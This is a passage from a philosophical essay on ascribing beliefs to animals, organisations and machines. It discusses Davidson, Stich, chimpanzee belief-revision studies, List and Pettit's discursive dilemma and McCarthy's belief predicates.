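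Fodor's followers object that a disposition itself needs explaining. A sugar cube tends to dissolve in water because of its structure, and a person who tends to look in the refrigerator must also have some structure that makes her do so. Schwitzgebel can accept this and still deny that the structure must be the same in every believer, or that it must contain a sentence.

The structure might instead resemble a map. Elisabeth Camp argued in 2007 that maps have meaningful parts and rules for combining them, yet differ from sentences. Suppose the climate controller keeps a floor plan with a dot for each member of the family. If it can show Grandpa upstairs and Mary downstairs, it can also show Mary upstairs and Grandpa downstairs, so its representations are systematic. A plan with five dots gives the distances between all ten pairs of people without a separate entry for each pair. When Grandpa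 walks into the kitchen, the controller moves one dot, which changes four of those distances. A list of sentences would need four corrections, or a rule for working them out.

A floor plan that marks each person with a dot can't easily show that Grandpa is in the kitchen or the bathroom, because his dot has to go in one place. It also can't easily show that nobody in the family likes a cold bedroom. Camp thought that mapmakers could add symbols for some of these purposes, but that general statements like the one about bedrooms remain hard for maps. If a creature's behaviour shows that it has such thoughts, that is evidence that it stores them in a form more like a sentence, though a map may be enough for a creature that only finds its way around.

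### The recent defence

Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum revived Fodor's hypothesis in *The Best Game in Town* (2023). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists them among its current proponents, along with researchers in neuroscience, experimental psychology and computer modelling. They described a language of thought by six features:

- it has separate parts;
- a part stays the same whichever role it fills, as "Mary" does in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John";
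- it applies predicates to things;
- it has logical operators such as "not" and "or";
- many different kinds of reasoning can use its representations;
- its contents can be abstract, and need not resemble what they represent.

They argued that these features tend to occur together, citing evidence from visual perception, fast automatic reasoning in adults, and the behaviour of infants and animals. They allowed that minds use other formats as well. This argument improves on "what else could it be?" because researchers know what to look for and can test whether sentences explain the evidence better than maps. But each feature can occur without some of the others. The floor plan, for example, has separate parts but no way to express "or". An experiment that finds two or three of the features therefore supports the hypothesis only to the extent that there is evidence that the rest accompany them.

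The philosopher David Chalmers made a different criticism in a commentary on the article. He distinguished the claim that mental representations have structure from Fodor's stronger claim that thinking is computation on symbols. He accepted the first and rejected the second, and thought Quilty-Dunn and his colleagues had defended only the first. The difference matters for networks, which might represent Mary and John in a structured way while processing information only through arithmetic on weights. Such a network would contain something like sentences, but it would not perform the computation on symbols that Fodor thought was needed to use them.

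### What B(s,p) requires

McCarthy did not object to stored sentences. As early as 1959 he had proposed a program that would keep sentences in memory and reason from them, and Ramsey and colleagues cite his papers as examples of such models. In his design, a camera image might be an array of 512 × 512 × 3 numbers, but sentences would state what the array represented. He hoped that a belief predicate that ascribed the program's stored sentences to it would meet his criteria for a good one. He admitted that it would be somewhat embarrassing if a predicate that ascribed an entirely different set met them just as well.

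Storing a sentence can thus be evidence for a belief predicate, but it doesn't make the predicate correct, and not every stored sentence counts as a belief. If the climate controller's memory also holds its sales brochure, which includes the sentence "This is the finest climate controller in the world", and no process ever uses it, then ascribing that belief to the controller explains nothing and is excluded on grounds of economy.

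B(s,p) requires only that a system's beliefs depend on its internal state s. If the observer has described the machine's states fully enough, its beliefs can't change unless its state changes. This requirement is much weaker than Fodor's. Network A meets it with 73 numbers and no sentences, a floor plan meets it with dots, and a brain that stores Mentalese would also meet it. If psychologists found Mentalese in people, an observer would have a good reason to match her table for people to it, but no reason to change her table for the thermostat.

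B(s,p) also doesn't imply that one can remove a single belief and leave the others unchanged. McCarthy needed to be able to do this because he defined a free action as one that the machine would not have performed if its belief "I should do X now" had been "I shouldn't do X now". As in the skiing example, he put the separate components into the observer's approximate theory. Two observers could therefore agree about everything Clouseau believes and still use theories that differ on whether his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train exposed the butler. If Clouseau's memory has a separate item for each belief, they can in principle settle the matter by finding out which item he used, but if it works like Network A, there may be nothing in his head that would settle it.

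## Animals

The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see it swerve, so he runs on to the oak, rears up, scratches at the trunk and barks into the branches. Anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that they would almost certainly be right.

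Saying that the dog believes the cat is in the tree explains why he is barking at an empty tree, given that he wants the cat. The belief is false, so the report does more than record where the cat is. But Davidson (1982), in *Rational Animals*, used the same story to argue that a dog has no beliefs. He did not object to reporting a belief in words the believer doesn't know, as with Sebastian and Naples, but he thought a believer must have some language.

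### The oldest tree in sight

Suppose we say that a dog believes a cat went up an oak, and the oak is the oldest tree in sight. Davidson asked whether the dog also thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, or that it went up the same tree as last time. He found these questions hard to make sense of. They would have answers for a person, because someone can believe that the cat is in the oak without having any idea how old the oak is. We could say instead that the dog believes, *of* that oak, that the cat went up it, and leave open how the dog thinks of the oak. Davidson replied that the dog must still think of the oak in some way, and doubted that the dog could think of it even as a tree.

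1. What a belief is about depends on its place in a dense network of other beliefs.
2. To believe that a cat went up an oak, one therefore needs many general beliefs about trees, most of them true. Examples are that trees grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. No particular list is compulsory.
3. Only a very complex pattern of behaviour could justify ascribing such a network, and where there is no such pattern there is no thought.
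4. Only creatures with a language have that pattern of behaviour.

It follows that the dog has no belief about the oak. But Davidson didn't prove step 4, and he admitted that these considerations suggest only that there can't be much thought without language. Step 2 is also a weaker objection to the dog's having beliefs than it looks. The dog has probably never considered whether trees burn, but he treats them as things that stay put, that cats can climb and that he can't. If no particular list of beliefs about trees is required, Davidson needs to explain why the dog's list is too short. McCarthy required much less, only that a believer believe enough of the obvious consequences of its beliefs.

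In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) proposed that we may mention something when ascribing a belief to an animal only if we need it to describe what the relevant occasions have in common. This may also answer the question about the oldest tree. Suppose a sea creature moves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. That description covers all the behaviour, so ascribing a belief about food would explain nothing more. Another animal gets food in many different ways and in response to many different cues. These occasions share only the fact that the animal could do something to get food, or that the situation resembled one in which it could, so ascribing a belief about food is justified.

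Bennett applied the rule to a monkey that gives an alarm call. The monkey might want its companions to believe that a leopard is nearby, or it might only want them to climb a tree. If its companions can use the information about the leopard in several ways, and the monkey calls whenever any of these would help, then its calls have in common that a leopard is nearby rather than that climbing would help.

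An observer can test Malcolm's dog in a similar way by watching him chase cats towards old trees and young ones. If he runs to whichever tree the cat was heading for, she doesn't need the trees' ages to describe what he does. She can then leave "The cat is in the oldest tree in sight" out of Bel(s) and keep "The cat is in that oak". This shows that the dog doesn't think of the oak as old, but not how he does think of it.

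### Fido's bone

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, thought there were good arguments on both sides. In his example, a dog called Fido sees his master bury a meaty bone in the back yard, then goes out and paws at the spot. The natural explanation is that Fido believes the bone is buried there and wants to get it. His beliefs also seem to combine as ours do. If he believes his master will open the door when he scratches at it, and that he could reach a bone through the open door, he may infer that scratching will get him the bone. Humans and the higher animals have a common ancestry and behave in similar ways, so Stich found it hard to believe that beliefs and desires could explain what people do but not what dogs do.

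Yet Fido has no beliefs about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear or the collar bone of a blue whale. A realistic plastic bone covered in flavoured soy protein would fool him, and nobody could explain the difference to him. We wouldn't say that a human this incurably ignorant of bones had beliefs about them. The same goes for meat, yards and burying. Explaining Fido's behaviour therefore requires ascribing a belief to him that no English sentence seems to state.

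The philosopher David Armstrong had suggested that when we say a dog believes his master is at the door, we mean that the dog has concepts of his own that pick out the same man and the same door, and another that covers roughly the same cases as our word "at". Animal psychologists might need generations to discover exactly what these concepts are. Stich objected that no English belief report works like this. Suppose the people who will audit Jones's class happen to be exactly the people who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. If Jones believes that the department chairman will audit his class, it doesn't follow that he believes the chairman has seen a giant panda born in captivity.

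Armstrong could get around this by inventing a new verb that does work as he wanted, so Stich added a deeper objection. If psychologists found the exact combination of shape, surface chemistry, hardness and colour that makes Fido respond to something as a bone, they would know which things fall under Fido's concept. But they couldn't report that Fido believes an object with these properties is in front of him, because only someone who knew a lot of geometry and organic chemistry could believe that.

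Stich concluded that we can comfortably state what someone believes only if that person shares much of our own network of beliefs, whereas Davidson required the network to be mostly true. In Stich's view, the ordinary concept of belief combines a role in producing behaviour with a content that we can express, and doesn't settle whether something with only the first has beliefs. He therefore didn't infer that dogs have no beliefs.

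Stich acknowledged that allowing beliefs without expressible content has an awkward consequence. We find out whether a belief is true by checking the sentence that states it, so a belief that no sentence can state seems to be neither true nor false. Malcolm's dog would then not be wrong about the cat, although his mistake made the story persuasive.

### A dog and an English sentence

Stich's deeper objection relies on the rule that an ordinary belief report can use only concepts the believer has. McCarthy's B(s,p) does not require this, so a thermostat can believe "The room is too cold" without the concept of a room. McCarthy wrote in 1983 that there could be "no law against" studying the relation between a dog and the sentence "The bone is under the bush".

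McCarthy's example was a child who says that Fido thinks the bone is in her left hand. She could have described what Fido saw or predicted what he would do next, but McCarthy thought she ascribes the belief because it covers more of her experience than either of these. She may have forgotten whether Fido saw the bone or smelled it, and she may not know whether he will jump up, whine or push at her hand with his nose. She can still be confident about where he thinks the bone is. Anything he does to get it will make sense on the principle that he does what he thinks will achieve his goals. McCarthy compared her use of the concept of belief to a physicist's use of entropy or momentum.

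Davidson accepted that such explanations work, but denied that their success proves them true. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain one's flight by saying that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane and believed it could do so by moving as it did. This explanation would be false, even though he was justified in giving it, given what he knew. McCarthy's ascriptionism leaves less room for a distinction between useful and true explanations, since on that view things have beliefs only in the sense that it is useful to ascribe beliefs to them.

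An observer who agrees with McCarthy can ask for a better L than English. She might coin the word "fidobone" for anything with the combination of properties that Stich imagined psychologists discovering. "There is a fidobone in front of me" fits Fido's behaviour more closely than the same sentence with "bone", because "fidobone" applies to the soy-covered plastic and not to the whale's collar bone. Fido can still be wrong about where a fidobone is, for example if someone has moved the one under the bush.

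A fidobone is by definition whatever Fido responds to as a bone, so he can never mistake something else for a fidobone. Whether this makes "fidobone" a better word than "bone" for describing his beliefs depends on his goal. If he wants a good flavour and something to chew, a plastic bone gives him both, and it would be odd to call him mistaken. If he wants food, he has made an error, and describing it requires the word "bone". An observer faces a similar choice when deciding whether a thermostat's beliefs are about the room or the air touching its sensor.

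*Why we can't say what animals think* (Beck, 2013) offers a different explanation of Stich's difficulty. Beck asks why nobody can say precisely what animals think if they do have definite thoughts. Possible reasons are that researchers haven't had enough time, that animals can't tell them, and that the thoughts have unfamiliar contents. Beck considers it more likely that animal thoughts have a different format from language. *Can we really know what animals are thinking?* (Beck, 2019), written after the death of the research chimpanzee Sarah, describes the limits on what we can know about animals' thoughts as limits in principle.

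Suppose that a dog estimates the number of treats in a bowl with an internal signal that is usually within 20% of the true number. The signal is usually between 8 and 12 for 10 treats, and between 16 and 24 for 20. "There are 10 treats" is too exact to describe the dog's estimate, and "There are about 10 treats" leaves out how rough the estimate is. An observer can fix this by adding ranges or probability distributions to L. The exactness of "10" comes from English, not from the dog, as with the ratio of 2 in the Celsius example.

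A better L therefore helps with contents that English expresses too crudely, but it doesn't remove the mismatch in format, because a sentence about a range has a subject and a predicate, while the signal only rises and falls. This mismatch doesn't prevent ascribing beliefs with B(s,p), but if Beck is right, adding vocabulary to L will not make the sentence state the dog's thought exactly as the dog has it.

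### Surprise and the concept of belief

Davidson relied on a second, shorter argument rather than on the network of beliefs. This argument would apply however good the observer's language was.

1. To have any beliefs, a creature must have the concept of belief.
2. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have a language.
3. A creature without a language therefore has no beliefs.

Davidson defended premise 1 by discussing surprise. In his example, he believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. To be surprised, he must not only stop believing the coin is there but also be aware of the difference between what he believed and what he now believes, and that awareness is a belief about a belief. He claimed that anything with beliefs can be surprised in this way.

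For premise 2, Davidson argued that the concept of belief includes the idea that a belief can be false, and so the idea of a world that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. He suggested that people acquire this idea by responding to the same things and to each other's responses. Teaching notes from Florida State University, *Donald Davidson*, illustrate this with two monkeys that normally scream when they see a lion. In poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle, and the other can notice that this response doesn't fit the lion. A monkey on its own could misjudge a lion and suffer for it, but it couldn't think of its response as a mistake. Davidson admitted that he didn't know how to show that communication is the only way to acquire the idea.

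Premise 1 is the less plausible. Malcolm thought that a dog could believe the cat was in the oak without being aware of believing it, and that the dog would need language only for the awareness. The philosopher Adina Roskies argued in *Davidson on Believers* that no single meaning of "concept of belief" makes both premises true. For instance, if the phrase means an understanding that beliefs can be true or false, a dog might have beliefs without the concept, but if it means only an ability to correct one's errors, a dog might have the concept without language. One can accept both premises by giving the phrase a different meaning in each, but then the conclusion doesn't follow.

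Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, reads Davidson as a sceptic who held only that we could never confirm that a creature without language has beliefs. She considers young vervet monkeys, which often give the wrong alarm call. On one interpretation, adults correct them and their calls improve. This looks like learning that a call was wrong, but they might only be acquiring new habits. Davidson compared toilet training a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow, since neither the dog nor the tub learns a concept. On Couto's reading, Davidson and McCarthy could agree about which beliefs are useful to ascribe to a dog, but would disagree about whether there is anything to confirm beyond that usefulness.

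### Chimpanzees that change their minds

An experimenter can test whether an animal's choices change as beliefs should when the evidence changes. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) gave chimpanzees conflicting evidence about where food was, for example by showing them the inside of a box or shaking it so they heard something (University of St Andrews, 2025). The chimpanzees kept their first choice when the new evidence was weaker than the old, and changed it when the new evidence was stronger.

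*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), the abstract of a talk, reports four experiments. In each of the first two, 15 chimpanzees saw or heard evidence that food was in one of two places and chose between them. They then received evidence for the other place and chose again. They switched significantly more often when the first evidence was weaker than the second (χ² = 14.03 in one experiment and 20.52 in the other, p < .001 in both).

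These results support ascribing beliefs that meet McCarthy's criterion of reasonable change. They also show that a table of locations is too coarse. Suppose that one chimpanzee has seen food in the left box and another has only heard something rattle there. Both choose the left box, so if L contains only "The food is on the left" and "The food is on the right", an observer ascribes the same beliefs to them. But they will respond differently to a noise from the right box. The observer could add sentences that express degrees of confidence, such as "The food is almost certainly on the left", or sentences about evidence, such as "What I saw on the left was food".

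The third experiment, with 22 chimpanzees, helps to decide between these explanations. Some chimpanzees saw food through blurry glass and chose that place. The experimenter then revealed a screen, which either had a picture of an apple glued to it or was transparent. Others chose a place because of a rattling sound, and the experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which couldn't. The picture and the stone removed the reason for the first choice without giving direct evidence that the food was in the other place. The chimpanzees switched more often after seeing them than after seeing the transparent screen or the leaf (χ² = 16.27, p < .001), and the effect was about the same for sights and sounds.

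Confidence alone doesn't explain why a picture of an apple should make a chimpanzee less sure that there is food behind the glass. An observer can explain this by supposing that the chimpanzee connected its choice with what it had seen, and now took that to be a picture. Schleihauf went further and told ScienceAlert that the result was evidence that chimpanzees are aware of why they hold certain beliefs, which would be a serious problem for Davidson if true. But a chimpanzee could believe "What I saw was a picture" without thinking about its own beliefs, because that belief is about the apple and the screen. Davidson could say that the animal first believed one thing and then another, like a man who finds no coin in his pocket but isn't surprised. The experiment is better evidence that chimpanzees have beliefs than that they have the concept of belief.

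In the fourth experiment, a competitor chose the opposite place from each of the 22 chimpanzees. The chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had any evidence, though not always what it was. Chimpanzees changed their choice more often when they had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than when they had evidence and the competitor had none. This result was much less clear-cut than the others (z = 2.02, p = .043). It suggests that chimpanzees take account of what others have had a chance to see or hear, which is not the same as ascribing a belief to them.

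### Do apes ascribe false beliefs?

To test directly whether an animal has the concept of belief, researchers check whether it expects others to act on false beliefs. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes a version for children in which a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, another doll moves the marble to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket is going by what Sally believes, since the marble isn't there. According to *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017), chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans showed no reliable evidence of passing earlier tests of this kind.

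Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues reported a different result in 2016. They showed apes films in which a man watched someone in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. The figure left while the man was away, and the man then came back to look for it. An eye tracker recorded where the apes looked as he approached. They tended to look first at the haystack where he would wrongly expect to find the figure. Bugnyar (2017) noted in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* that this method came from research on infants who couldn't yet answer questions.

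The 2017 helping study measured what apes did rather than where they looked. Someone moved an object from one box to another, and a person then tried to open the first box. If she had watched the move, she presumably wanted something other than the object, but if she had missed it, she was probably looking for the object in the wrong place. The apes' choice of which box to open for her depended on whether she had watched the move.

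Both results have a simpler explanation, that apes expect a person to look for an object where that person last saw it. This rule involves seeing but not belief. In 2019, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues tried to narrow the possibilities with a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Some apes had learned from close up that it was opaque, and others that they could see through it. When a man in a film stood behind such a barrier while an object moved, only the apes that had learned it was opaque expected him to search in the wrong place. They must therefore have used their own experience to work out what he could see, but they might still have relied on a rule about seeing.

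The infant test behind the 2016 study has also failed a replication attempt. In the original 2007 version, most of 20 two-year-olds looked towards the place where a person with a false belief was about to reach. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* repeated the test with 160 children and found no evidence that they anticipated the person's action, even when she had no false belief. This weakens the argument that apes understand false beliefs because they perform like infants, but it doesn't refute the ape studies, in which the animals did look to where the person was about to act.

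If apes do ascribe false beliefs, they have the concept of belief without a language, and Davidson's premise 2, that the concept requires language, is wrong. If they don't, they lack beliefs themselves only if his premise 1, that having beliefs requires the concept of belief, is right, and a chimpanzee choosing between two boxes has no need to consider what anyone thinks. An observer listing the apes' beliefs in a table must decide whether to include "The man thinks it is in the left haystack". McCarthy's preference for economy favours "The man last saw it in the left haystack" unless she finds an ape whose behaviour can be explained only by a belief about what the man thinks.

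## Organisations

Someone studying a company's beliefs can read its minutes and rules and interview its employees, whereas an observer of chimpanzees has to work out their beliefs from where they look and which box they choose. McCarthy meant B(s,p) to cover corporations, but he didn't say what a corporation's state s would be. It could be the members' opinions, the votes they have cast, the records of earlier decisions, or the procedures that turn votes into decisions.

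An organisation's views can differ from those of most of its members. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) describes a political party that announces in January, after a majority vote, that it will cut taxes. In June, after another vote, it announces that it will spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Suppose the party has three members, who all agree that the first two policies together would require the third. Ann wants only the tax cut, Ben wants only the defence spending, and Cath wants both and accepts the other cuts. The first two policies each pass by two votes to one, and together they commit the party to spending cuts that Ann and Ben oppose.

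If the party had voted on other spending first, Ann and Ben would have ruled out cutting it. The tax cut would then have passed, and the party would have had to give up the defence spending. The members' opinions are the same in both histories, but the party ends up with different policies. To ascribe different beliefs to the party in the two cases, an observer therefore has to include its records in s.

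### Three accounts of group belief

On the summative view, a group believes p when most of its members do. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held in 1975 that calling the industrial working class determined to resist anti-union laws means that all or most industrial workers are determined to resist them. This is plausible for a social class, which has no meetings or minutes, so a belief ascribed to it can hardly rest on anything except its members' attitudes.

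The summative view is less plausible for groups whose members act together. Margaret Gilbert imagined a case in which every member of the Zuni tribe believes that the north is the region of force and destruction but is afraid to tell the others. On the summative view, the tribe believes this because every member does. Gilbert doubted that the tribe believes it, and Kallestrup (2025) describes her cases as attempts to show that members' beliefs are not sufficient for group belief.

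On Gilbert's own account, a group believes p when its members jointly commit themselves to accepting p as a body. For example, some members of a committee might rank candidate B first and C last, while others rank C first and B last, and everyone puts A in the middle. If they settle on A, Gilbert's account implies that the committee believes A should get the job, whereas the summative view implies that it doesn't, because none of its members believes this.

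A third view treats the organisation itself as the system to interpret. In *Organizations as true believers*, Tollefsen (2002) gives the example of Ford. We can predict that Ford will discount its large vehicles when petrol prices rise if we assume that it wants to avoid losses and believes that fewer people buy them when petrol is expensive. Even if an old pricing rule triggered the discounts and no current manager had ever agreed to any statement about large vehicles, the belief would still explain the discounts. An interpreter could therefore ascribe it to Ford, although there would be no joint commitment to support it.

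This view is the closest to McCarthy's, but Tollefsen's *Interpreting Organizations* adds a requirement that a thermostat doesn't meet. An organisation must have a rational point of view, from which it deliberates and which is a locus of authority and responsibility.

### Three judges and a contract

List and Pettit take their main example from legal scholars. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Let p be "There was a valid contract" and q be "The defendant's behaviour breached it". The law makes the defendant liable if and only if both are true.

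| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's answers are consistent. But if B ascribes to the court whatever a majority accepts, Bel(s) contains p, q and "not (p and q)". This fails McCarthy's criterion of obvious consequences, because "p and q" follows obviously from p and q but isn't in Bel(s). It also fails his criterion of consistency, because the three sentences can't all be true. McCarthy tolerated some contradictions, but this one concerns the question the court has to settle.

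Under a premise-based procedure, the judges vote on p and on q, and the court draws the conclusion. It accepts both premises and finds the defendant liable. Under a conclusion-based procedure, each judge decides individually whether the defendant is liable and the court counts only those verdicts, so the defendant goes free. The court then believes that p and q aren't both true, but an observer needn't ascribe to it a view about either one separately. A person who had forgotten which one was false might be in the same position. Philosophers call the conflict between the two procedures the discursive dilemma.

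The judges' opinions are the same whichever procedure the court uses, so the observer must include the procedure in s to know what the court believes. She can't avoid this by keeping the majority's conclusion and dropping a premise, because p and q have equal support and the votes give no reason to drop one rather than the other.

A premise-based procedure can give a group a belief that none of its members has. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to make this sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. The first doubts that the guard would work, the second that the danger is serious, and the third that they can bear the loss. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has two supporters, so the company decides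 to buy the guard.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. They considered every possible rule for turning the members' judgments into a collective set, where the sentences include p, q, "p and q" and its negation. They assumed that each member's judgments are complete (for every sentence, she accepts it or its negation), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts whatever follows from what she accepts, if it is among the sentences under consideration). They wanted the group's judgments to have the same three properties, and the rule to meet three conditions:

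- Universal domain: it works for every combination of judgments that such members could have.
- Anonymity: it doesn't matter which member holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a sentence depends only on who accepts that sentence, and in the same way for every sentence.

No rule for two or more people meets all these conditions. The table of judges proves this for a court of three.

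1. By anonymity and systematicity, only the number of judges who accept a sentence can matter, and sentences with equal support must get the same result.
2. Two judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not (p and q)". The court must therefore accept all three sentences or none.
3. If it accepts all three, closure adds "p and q", which contradicts the third.
4. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", since it hasn't accepted the negation. Closure then requires it to accept p, which it didn't.

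For a larger odd number of judges, we can add judges in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both. Each pair gives all three sentences in step 2 one more supporter, so the argument still works. With an even number, the judges can split equally between "p and q" and its negation, and the court must then accept both sentences or neither.

A group can escape by giving up one of the demands, at a cost.

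Giving up universal domain means relying on the members to disagree only in ways that keep the group's judgments consistent. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) identifies one such pattern, in which the members can be lined up so that, for every sentence, all those who accept it stand on one side of all those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the middle member on everything, so its judgments are as consistent as hers. The three judges don't fit this pattern. The votes on p and q require judge 3 to stand in the middle, but she is the only one who accepts "p and q", which requires her to stand at one end. If judge 2 came to reject q as well, judge 1 could stand in the middle, and the majority would adopt his views. Discussion might change judge 2's mind in this way, but a court can't rely on that.

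A group that gives up anonymity can let one person decide, perhaps only when the votes conflict. List and Pettit compare this to the authority of company directors, which shareholders can revolt against. The drawback is that some members' judgments count for more than others'.

The premise-based procedure violates systematicity, because the group votes on some sentences and derives the rest. As a result, the group can overrule a unanimous vote, as the employees' company does. Members may also disagree about which sentences are the premises. One person may infer from p and q that the defendant is liable, while another may be so sure he isn't liable that she doubts p or q.

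A group can instead give up completeness and accept only what a large enough majority supports. For three sentences, counting each with its negation as one, a majority of more than two-thirds ensures consistency. If more than two-thirds of the judges accepted p, more than two-thirds accepted q and more than two-thirds accepted "not (p and q)", fewer than a third would reject each. At least one judge would then accept all three, which no consistent judge does. But in a court of three, "more than two-thirds" means everyone, and the judges in the table are not unanimous on any of the sentences, so their court could not reach a verdict.

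List and Pettit thought the two remaining options, giving up consistency or closure in the group's own judgments, were too irrational to guide action.

The theorem implies that if we derive a group's beliefs from its members' opinions one sentence at a time, using the same anonymous rule for each, the result will not always be complete and rational. A good belief predicate for a court may still exist, because McCarthy never required a system to have an opinion on every sentence, and B(s,p) can use the court's records and procedures as well as its members' judgments.

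### Can a group choose its beliefs?

If a group's belief depends on what its members agree to accept, it seems they could agree on whatever suits them. An individual can't choose beliefs this way. For example, nobody comes to believe that smoking is harmless just because the belief would be profitable.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey uses corporate lying as an objection to joint acceptance accounts of group belief, such as Gilbert's. In the version on Oxford University Press's blog, the directors of Philip Morris all believe that smoking is highly addictive and linked to lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they jointly accept, as the company's official position, that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful, and the company says so in its advertising. The company seems to be lying, but if joint acceptance is belief, it believes what it says and so isn't lying. *The Epistemology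 of Groups*, a review of Lackey's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calls the objection compelling. Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, argues that it isn't decisive. One possible defence is that the directors agreed only to tell the public this, not to accept it as true.

Lackey's alternative again depends on the members' own beliefs. According to *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021), she holds that a group believes p if and only if a significant percentage of its operative members (roughly, those with the authority to make its decisions) believe p, and their combined grounds for believing it do not form a substantively incoherent set. Suppose half the directors of a heating company expect sales to fall because they think the winter will be mild, and the other half because they think it will be so severe that customers can't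 get to the shops. These grounds contradict each other, so on Lackey's account the board does not believe that sales will fall, even though every director does.

*The Group Agent Account and the Pluralistic Ignorance Problem* (2025) changes Lackey's tobacco example to argue against her account. In the new version, the directors tell each other that the evidence shows smoking to be dangerous, and decide to deny it in public. Each of them distrusts the science and thinks smoking is safe because people have done it for years, but keeps quiet for fear of being sacked. On Lackey's account, the board believes that smoking is safe, so its denial is sincere. Yet the directors tell senior managers that the company is going to lie, and take precautions against leaks. The directors' private opinions don't explain this behaviour, but ascribing to the board the belief that smoking is dangerous does.

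The same paper describes a jury whose members all privately think the defendant is guilty, out of racial bias they are ashamed to admit. They assess the evidence properly and acquit him. The paper ascribes to the jury the belief that he is innocent, and says that the jury responded to the evidence although its members didn't. Since juries also acquit when guilt is unproven, "The evidence doesn't show that he is guilty" might be a safer sentence to use.

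An observer using McCarthy's criteria can handle both tobacco cases. His criterion for assertions makes an exception for goals that involve lying, and protecting sales is such a goal here, so she can look at what else the company does. If it denies the danger in advertisements but charges its own employees more for health insurance if they smoke, she has a reason to ascribe the belief that smoking is dangerous. Although the directors choose what the company announces, denying the danger wouldn't explain the higher charges.

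Some philosophers conclude that groups only accept things and never believe them, because groups adopt their views partly to serve their goals. Behaviour alone may not show whether they are right. Ford would discount its large vehicles whether it believed that demand was falling or merely accepted this for planning purposes, so an observer can use either word to predict the discounts.

### Do the members already explain everything?

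In *Against Group Cognitive States*, Rupert objects to all non-summative accounts because a group's mental states would add nothing to explanations of what happens. Suppose Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system and hires Sally. Members of a committee voted to make her an offer, someone sent the letter, and someone else arranged her pay. Their beliefs and actions, together with the letters and computers they used, explain everything that happened, so there is no need to add an intention of Microsoft's own.

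Critics replied that the same reasoning would also rule out Sally's beliefs, because in principle her neurons explain everything she does. Rupert answered first that each of us has first-person evidence of having mental states, and there is no such evidence for groups. His second answer was that psychology picks out patterns that neuroscience could describe only as an awkward jumble, whereas explanations of Microsoft and of its employees both use beliefs and intentions. If the employees' beliefs already explain what Microsoft does, we don't need to ascribe beliefs to Microsoft as well.

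Sprevak and Statham (2015), in *Group minds and explanatory simplicity*, deny that leaving out the group makes an explanation simpler. A belief of Microsoft's would add another instance of a familiar kind of state, but no new kind. They argue that the number of instances doesn't count against groups either, although one of their examples seems to support Rupert. Wolfgang Pauli could have explained the energy missing from a type of radioactive decay by supposing that each decay released a million tiny particles, but he was right to prefer one.

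Rupert's argument is strongest for an observer who has the complete explanation in terms of individuals. Sprevak and Statham say that, for a new operating system, this explanation would include the beliefs and desires of the executives and every programmer, their meetings and emails, and the company's departments and rules. A competitor trying to predict Microsoft's next product has almost none of this, so the company's beliefs don't duplicate an explanation she already has. McCarthy gave the same kind of reason for ascribing beliefs to a program whose current state we can't see. Rupert could agree that ascribing beliefs to Microsoft is useful, and he allows that "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system" may not be false. But he denies that Microsoft has a mental state of its own that makes it true.

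One might then call the company's beliefs useful fictions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* reports that this view has had little appeal for philosophers working on groups, partly because holding organisations responsible, as in the tobacco lawsuits, seems to presuppose that they literally have such states. Lackey cites a 1984 case in which the US Department of Defense accused National Semiconductor of selling it badly tested computer chips and falsifying the records. The company accepted responsibility only as a company, and no employee was liable. The case shows that the law can treat a company as the wrongdoer, but not that the company had a belief of its own, since a court might do the same for convenience or because nobody could prove who knew what.

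A sceptic can also object that Ford's beliefs might belong to its executives. When we predict that a car will stop at a red light, the belief that the light is red belongs to the driver. The comparison suits a firm that does whatever its owner decides, because it is simpler to ascribe the firm's beliefs to the owner. It doesn't suit the employees who bought the safety guard, because none of them thought the company should buy it. To predict the purchase from their beliefs, an observer would need their views on all three premises and the rule for combining them.

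## Computers and language models

An observer can in principle read the full state of a computer program, unlike that of a company or a chimpanzee. McCarthy still found beliefs useful for describing time-sharing systems, which were among the most complicated programs of his time. A time-sharing system divides one computer among many users so that each can work as though he had it to himself. Such systems often ran for years with constant small changes, and the people who repaired them often hadn't written them. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he imagined a user complaining that the system won't run his program. The system might believe that he doesn't want to run, that he has just run, that he has used up his quota, or that his program needs something that is unavailable.

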